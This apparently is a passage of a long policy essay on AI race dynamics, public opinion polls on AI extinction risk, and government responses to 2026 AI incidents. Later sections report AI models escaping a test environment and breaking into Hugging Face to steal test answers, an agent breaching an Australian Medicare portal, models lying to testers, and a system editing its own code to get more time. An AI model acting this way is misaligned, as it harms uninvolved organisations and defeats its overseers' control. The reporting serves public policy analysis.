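For example, suppose the prize is 100, the cost of deploying is 10, the chance of safety is 50% and the loss is 300. The leader expects 50 − 150 − 10 = −110, and the follower expects −150. Both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose 40 less. If the loss rises to 3,000, the leader expects −1,460 and the follower −1,500, so the difference is still 40. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger loss widens this region, which here runs from 20 to 320 when the loss is 300 and from 20 to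 3,020 when the loss is 3,000.

Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race because a state that holds back from a first strike survives. It compares an expected loss of 110 from striking with no loss from waiting, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's race, a state that holds back still suffers the disaster because its rival's AI causes it.

Fear can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Deploying first then reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 30 if the loss from a disaster is 300, and 300 if the loss is 3,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified taking part in the race this way.

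Tan concludes that a warning shot would probably leave the race unchanged. It might convince both states that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but that raises *D*, which cancels out. If each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, the warning would make both race faster. This directly challenges Krueger's theory, because Tan's leaders race even though they fully understand that they could die.

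### What the race model assumes

Tan's result depends heavily on what leaders learn from a warning. An incident could also convince them that AI is harder to control than they thought, which lowers *π*. This effect does not cancel out, because a state wins the prize only if its AI is safe. In the example, leading stops being worthwhile once the chance of safety falls below 10%. An AI system that escaped despite its developers' care might therefore slow the race more than one that killed many people on a criminal's orders.

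The model also compares leading and following at the same moment, so waiting does not make the AI safer. Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and that a year of research raises the chance of safety from 50% to 60%. A state that waits then expects −120 if the loss is 300, slightly worse than the leader's −110. But if the loss is 3,000, it expects −1,200, much better than the leader's −1,460. The size of the disaster therefore affects the choice again once a delay makes the AI safer, even if the rival deploys it.

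The most important assumption is that somebody will deploy. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model an earlier decision, in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. In their model, both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, the countries may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

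Putting Tan's figures into a game where both governments can wait makes the difference clear. The table gives one government's expected result. If both deploy, each takes the loss and has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0 | −150 |
| Government deploys | −110 | −135 |

The government should deploy if its rival deploys and wait if its rival waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a deer together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the other will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the same distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*, calling the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, the usual reason for racing, then a race would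 also risk war between great powers and loss of control.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely governments think disaster is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates how high the chance must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If a disaster would be as bad as winning is good, the chance has to exceed 50%. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1%. A commenter objected that winning may be worth far more to a particular leader than the post assumes, since a superintelligence might save him from ageing and death. Self-preservation, which Krueger's theory relies on, could then give him a reason to hurry.

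In the table's example, where a disaster means a loss of 300, a government should wait if it thinks there is more than a 12% chance that its rival will wait too. If the loss is 3,000, a 1% chance is enough. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint, provided each side thinks the other might hold back. But a government may also expect to lose 200 if its rival wins with a safe AI, because it would then be at the rival's mercy. In that case, with the disaster loss still at 300, it would need to be at least 37% confident that the rival will wait. Real governments have demanded much more confidence than that, as the American government did when it insisted on inspections for a full test ban.

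None of these models uses data on how leaders have behaved, so they can show only which beliefs would make restraint reasonable. They suggest that fear of extinction makes an agreement possible but is not enough to produce one. Governments would also need to believe that they could detect cheating and that their rivals share the fear.

### Ways to change the payoffs

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and looks for ways to change the payoffs instead. A regulator could make the leader post a large sum before deploying and forfeit it if the AI had no independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. To make a state as cautious as the two states' combined interests require, the sum would have to be 2*D*, twice the loss one state would suffer in a global disaster. Tan admits that nobody could post that much, though a smaller sum would help. No regulator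 has such power over both the United States and China, which is the larger difficulty.

The states could also agree to share the prize. If each were sure of half, neither would gain by being first. In the example, guaranteeing the follower a share of about 48% would be enough. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 was a similar idea, but neither superpower much wanted to give up the advantage it hoped for, and AI may offer a larger advantage.

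Inspections would help early in the race, because a state that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Near the end they could increase the danger, because a state that learned its rival was about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize. A warning shot could still matter in his model if it frightened governments into adopting these measures, which is roughly what people who hope for an AI Chernobyl expect.

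### Whether people see extinction as a special loss

The calculations above assume that leaders treat a final disaster as far worse than a survivable one. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people do. It asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The study then asked those people whether going from no deaths to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%.

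A person who counts deaths should choose the first step, while someone who thinks mainly of the lost future should choose the second, because the survivors of the first catastrophe could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised an earlier version of the question, thought the second step was worse but correctly predicted that most people would disagree. Only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking chose the second step.

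Other participants saw altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the second step was worse.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
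| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future unless something reminds them of it. The British and American results mostly agree, but the effect of describing a catastrophe that sterilises people instead of killing them was not statistically significant in the American sample. By contrast, 24 of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause thought, without any prompt, that the step from near-extinction to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction. Campaigners who expect the word "extinction" to move the public may be assuming that others react as they do.

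People still care about extinction. In a separate American sample, 78% called it bad, and on average participants felt strongly that someone should prevent it. A catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is also bad enough to justify early action by almost any calculation. But the experiments cast doubt on whether the public will give a danger special treatment because it offers no second chance.

More recent surveys suggest that people would make preventing human extinction society's highest priority only if they thought extinction was much more likely than they do now. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. Chinese participants gave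 medians of 15% and 40%. When another American group ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and his colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment, they first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This reduced the median threshold people gave for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it had no significant effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

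The paper suggests that such priorities may be fairly fixed. That may be too strong, because the untrained groups in the two experiments differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Most of the participants were American, and the surveys took place between July 2022 and March 2024, so opinions may have changed since. Still, the results give reason to doubt that an argument about probabilities will produce public pressure. They are weaker evidence about presidents and ministers, whom neither team studied.

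### The ordinary case for prevention

Governments may be able to justify acting without any special concern about extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that American agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

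They then consider a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and research on AI safety. If these reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

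This argument assumes only that people want to stay alive, and it works even for a single country that ignores the benefits to everyone else. It avoids the usual appeal to future generations because that appeal would demand more than voters would tolerate. If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, governments should accept extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. Schubert's results support this judgement about voters.

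The weakest figure is the risk reduction of 0.1 points, which they defend as plausible but cannot measure. The precautions would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. If the estimates are even roughly right, the United States is neglecting measures that would benefit its own citizens at a modest price. This counts against the hopeful argument about elites that Muehlhauser wrote out, because leaders who reliably act on threats to their own lives should already have bought these precautions.

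A supporter of Krueger could answer that most leaders do not believe the estimates. The precautions are also a poor guide to what a government would do about AI, because Shulman and Thornley set aside no more than about $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance. Stopping the development of superintelligence would mean giving up much larger profits and possibly a military advantage, so a leader would need to be far more confident that the danger was real.

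## Whether people must see harm before they believe in a threat

Leaders who neglect cheap precautions may not believe in the danger, and people who study AI risk disagree about what would change those leaders' minds. Krueger blames inattention and false beliefs, which he thinks arguments, open letters and harmless incidents can correct. The reader who objected to his theory thought beliefs change when something visceral happens. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that small incidents make matters worse, because people who see one end harmlessly learn to ignore the next.

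The three views imply different trends in the polls. If Krueger is right, concern about AI should follow the news. If the reader is right, concern should stay low until a disaster, or rise mainly among people AI has already hurt. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, concern should rise sharply at the first alarm and fall as more alarms turn out to be false.

Studies of natural disasters offer some support to all three. The economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases of flood insurance in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then returned to their old level over roughly nine years. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, though the increase was a third as large. Some people therefore acted on news of a flood, but more acted after living through one. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter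 found that tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

### How concern about AI has moved

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One poll cannot show a trend, so the table shows results for other questions that pollsters have asked in the same words for several years. They come from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and several YouGov polls, most recently YouGov (2026).

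| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | People asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% (summer) | 51% (August) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) | 3,488 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% (May) | 3,270 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (late November) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) | 1,099 |
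| AI will affect society negatively (YouGov) | – | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) | 1,099 |

Pew and Gallup recruit people at random, while YouGov draws on a panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such panels out of its comparison because they can mislead badly. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample. YouGov's figures are therefore a better guide to changes over time than to the exact level of concern. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about extinction in April 2023, but its poll that November had only 1,989 respondents and later ones had about 1,100 each. A change of less than five or six points between two of the small polls could be due to chance.

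Concern about AI rose most sharply in 2023. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the December poll, and AI researchers signed two widely reported open letters about the dangers, but there was no AI disaster. This is the best polling evidence for Krueger's view, although people were also gaining experience of AI, if not of serious harm from it.

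Concern rose a second time in early 2025, again without a disaster. YouGov (2025) reports that the share of people expecting AI to affect society negatively went from 34% to 47% in about six months, and it was almost the same the next April. Gallup's figure rose eight points in the year to May 2026, which only returned it to its 2023 level. Concern in YouGov's question about extinction also dipped and recovered. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports its low point, 36% in late 2024.

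All the polls in the table came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Results from later polls differ on how much opinion changed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. But a YouGov article on a September poll is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Britons also became more worried that month, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

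YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents and could read the same warnings, so neither vivid experience nor better information explains the difference well, unless the two groups followed different news. As with COVID-19, people seem to take their view of the danger partly from their political side.

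The level of concern also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. But in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* used an open question, so people had to think of AI themselves, and 24% did. A person can be concerned about a disaster because it seems likely or because it would be terrible, and most of these questions do not separate the two.

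### Jobs, children and extinction

Worry about jobs is much more common than worry about extinction, but it has not grown much faster. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. It rose most among people aged 18 to 29, from 62% to 75%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also finds rising worry over job losses. But YouGov (2026) found that the share expecting fewer jobs, 63% in February 2026, had not changed significantly since September 2025.

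The share of workers worried about losing their own work or pay to AI has hardly changed. YouGov put it at 35% in July 2023, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. In the April poll, only 2% of Americans said they had already lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 74% knew of nobody who had. Most people who expect job losses are therefore relying on what they have read or heard, which counts against the view that people must experience harm before they believe in a threat.

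Pollsters have asked about children less consistently, and the closest thing to a trend is about schools. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought in March that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 79% worried about the effect of technology in general on children's development, and 41% worried that some technology would end the human race.

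No single fear clearly drove opinion in 2026. The strongest worries in YouGov's April poll were about more familiar things, with 63% very concerned about misleading fake videos and audio, 57% about a decline in human oversight and 54% about privacy. Fewer were very concerned about jobs (45%) or the end of the human race (18%). Even in September, after the warnings about AI agents, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% more about agents acting on their own.

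Many people who worry about AI do not treat it as an urgent political issue. In Jain's poll, from May and June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Americans also gave preventing extinction a low priority in the surveys by Coleman and his colleagues. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a higher figure from a June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI among their main concerns for the next five years, which is easier than ranking it in the top two.

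Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people have little confidence in either party to manage AI. These results give politicians reason to think voters would approve of a law, but less reason to think voters would punish them for not passing one.

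### The Lemoine effect

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed him, and Google fired him. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares named the Lemoine effect after him. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that other people correctly dismiss it because current systems are too weak to justify it. When a later system does justify the alarm, nobody wants to hear it again.

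Yudkowsky and Soares list several events of the kind people used to say would be taken as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic lied to the researchers testing them, and a system from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such events to a "dull reddish-brown line" that a company crosses on the way to a bright red one, getting used to each shade along the way.

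Even reasonable people can become less worried about a threat after seeing many harmless incidents. Suppose that one AI incident in a hundred is serious. Someone who has followed 20 incidents then has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never having seen a serious one. If she has seen none and judges by experience alone, she will conclude that such incidents are harmless, and she will usually be right about the next one too.

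Responses to YouGov's question about extinction fit the first half of this account. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. The second half fits badly, because concern had recovered to 45% by April 2026, after about 16 more months of small incidents, and among liberals it then rose well above its old level. If society had learned to ignore the alarm, concern should not have recovered this much. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a more ordinary pattern, in which the public discovers a problem and becomes alarmed, loses interest once it sees how costly the solution would be, and returns to the problem from time to time.

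The polls only partly test the Lemoine effect, because they measure general concern and the effect is about particular alarms. A better test would ask the same people about one kind of behaviour, such as an AI system lying to its operators, each time it made the news. Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right about sentience. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 55% of Americans opposed any legal rights for AI systems even if they became conscious, and 14% were in favour.

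The effect may also be stronger among specialists, who hear about every minor incident, than among the public, who hear about a few. Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 400 registered voters with about 120 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The voters thought AI risks were both more likely and more harmful, and more of them wanted to slow development. This is consistent with researchers having grown used to alarms but doesn't establish it, since they may also know more or have careers to protect, and very few of the 8,000 invited took part.

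### An hour of argument at Harvard

If Krueger is right, a good explanation should persuade people who have not thought about AI risk before. Kestin and Soares tested something close to this at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why superintelligence would probably kill everyone, Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

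Participants estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

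| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most, as Krueger would expect, and became more confident in them. The share of all participants who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, although nobody had died and participants had not even watched a film.

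But this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their estimate before the talk was already ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were not persuaded. The study had no comparison group and no later survey, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The result shows that argument can change the minds of interested newcomers for at least an hour, but not how a random voter would respond or whether the change lasts longer than the extra flood insurance did.

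### Which messages and comparisons persuade

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that campaigners tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't relate stories about extinction to their own lives. The results support the reader who told Krueger that abstract predictions do not move people.

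In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more. So warnings about extinction can raise concern, even if warnings about jobs are more effective.

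Small changes of wording seem to matter less. In April 2023 YouGov changed a poll because it worried that an earlier question had led people to assume that AI could end humanity. The level of concern in the new version was almost the same, at 46%. In another test, support for a six-month pause in some AI development was 58% with no context, 61% after an argument in favour and 60% after arguments on both sides.

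None of these tests varied the comparison, for example by telling one group that AI resembles nuclear weapons and another that it resembles a pandemic. Experiments with metaphors on other subjects have had mixed results. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime in an imaginary city as either a beast or a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely than those who read the virus version to want police and prisons, and less likely to want social reform. Three Dutch researchers later ran similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor.

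Comparing AI to nuclear weapons might transfer some of people's existing fear of nuclear war to AI. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 26% chose a pandemic. But an experiment that measured only support for regulation would probably find that the comparison made little difference, because 86% in Quinnipiac's September poll already wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It would be more useful to measure what people would give up, or whether a comparison moves AI into their top two issues.

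### What officials and other elites believe

There is much less evidence about the people who would have to act. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares report one unnamed policy adviser's impression that in June 2025 Congress generally did not seem to believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence, with "some important exceptions". This impression is now often misreported as a statistic about most members. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians who talk about winning the AI race may mean a race to better chatbots. If so, they have not recognised the danger, as Krueger thinks, whereas the leaders in Tan's model race in spite of it.

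The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed specialists in AI and national security in the spring of 2026. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 47% of them had worked in the Defense Department and 17% in or for Congress. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 87% thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercial sources, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security. IST thinks a shortage of technical expertise may partly explain this. Some of the specialists may also have understood the danger but thought three others were worse. Recognising what AI can do did not make it a priority for them, and the same is true of voters.

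Surveys of richer and better-educated citizens are a weak substitute for surveys of officials. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI. They chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. If officials resemble that group, they will be less cautious than voters, though the survey was not of officials. Participants preferred international rules to national ones in every country except the United States and China, whose agreement matters most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

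Some legislators have taken superintelligence seriously in public since June 2025. That September, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to have the government test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. By December, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, after months of briefings from the campaign group ControlAI. The American state legislators who called the agents' misbehaviour a warning shot in September 2026 had already sponsored AI safety laws. Like the audience at Harvard, these politicians chose to take part. Their support shows that argument and briefings can persuade some legislators before a disaster, but a bill with two sponsors is weak evidence of what the other 98 senators think.

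## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, AI systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. The break-ins made news around the world but killed no one, so they offer a rough test of the comparisons. Each comparison predicts a different response to an alarming event without deaths:

- Industrial accidents: legislators talk, but pass no binding law until people die.
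- An alien invasion: leaders restrain AI early because they understand the danger, and rival governments cooperate.
- Nuclear weapons: leaders take the technology seriously and hurry to stay ahead of their rivals.
- Pandemics: governments take emergency measures at once, then lose interest in prevention.
- Ordinary technologies: governments extend familiar rules and audits, and a president occasionally overreaches.

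### The two break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model kept for research, could attack computer systems. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien report in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the models escaped from the test environment around 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Covino and colleagues call this the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own.

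The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face stopped the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible.

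The Australian break-in happened earlier, but the public learned of it later. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to 19 June, based on documents the government gave to parliament. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, which may be a mistake for 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time.

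| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI found evidence of it | 18 or 19 July | By 12 August |
| Victim found out | About 13 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| Public found out | 16 July, and about OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
| Known harm | Exposed some internal data and credentials | Exposed non-public statistics, but no personal information |

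OpenAI said that AI was responsible, so nobody seriously disputed it. This is often the hardest of the warning-shot criteria to meet. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule required the company to report the Hugging Face attack, and that it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York. The Australian government did not notice the agent, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government about it. Officials then had almost two weeks to prepare before the public found out, though the documents show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach first.

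People drew nearly opposite lessons from the attack on Hugging Face. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety tests within a day of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without the restrictions of the leading American ones. Those models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack because the staff's requests looked like an attacker's, so the staff used a Chinese model instead. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this kind of disagreement, in which some people treat an AI incident as an argument for more AI.

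### What Washington had already done

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation, but it had begun to change its policy before the public knew about either break-in. Kahn and Forlini trace the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to find security flaws alarmed national security officials and financial regulators.

In early June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that he had postponed the signing less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The tests were voluntary, and the order gave officials no power to require licences.

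The government went further later that week, imposing export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

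The export controls count against the view that governments act only after a disaster. Nobody had been hurt, yet the controls were legally binding and deprived a large company of its best products for two weeks. They fit better with Narayanan and Kapoor's warning in May that governments would turn to extraordinary measures.

### Australia

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had just phoned Sam Altman to complain that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach a warning about developing AI without safeguards, but said the information was not particularly sensitive. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agents may have compromised three other government systems.

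The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and began an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had missed the break-in. It also plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. This is a change from December 2025, when it set aside earlier plans for mandatory AI rules and decided to rely mostly on existing laws.

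Australia is therefore the best example from 2026 of a nearly harmless incident prompting a government to act, as Krueger expects. Acting was easier for Australia because the agent had broken into the government's own system and because the country has no leading AI company that a strict law would hurt. The law is still only a plan, and Australia cannot by itself stop an American company from building a dangerous model.

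### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

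1. Controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats as risks and includes a request that companies ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that request to the summer's incidents. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

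The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place and should aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline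 for the auditors to finish their work.

This arrangement has the same weakness as the steamboat act of 1838, which left "safe" undefined. The companies will write the standards and hire their own auditors. The public also cannot see how the government reviews advanced models. In September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews, since Congress was trying to write its own rules.

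The accord may also have had political causes. It came five weeks before an election, while senators were discussing mandatory rules, so both Trump and the companies had reason to show that a voluntary agreement was enough. The incidents probably explain the accord's passage on hacking better than they explain the accord itself.

### Congress and the elections

Members of Congress responded to the incidents quickly, but mostly with policies they already had. On 2 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which included a section on the most advanced models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the secretary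 of homeland security ordered it.

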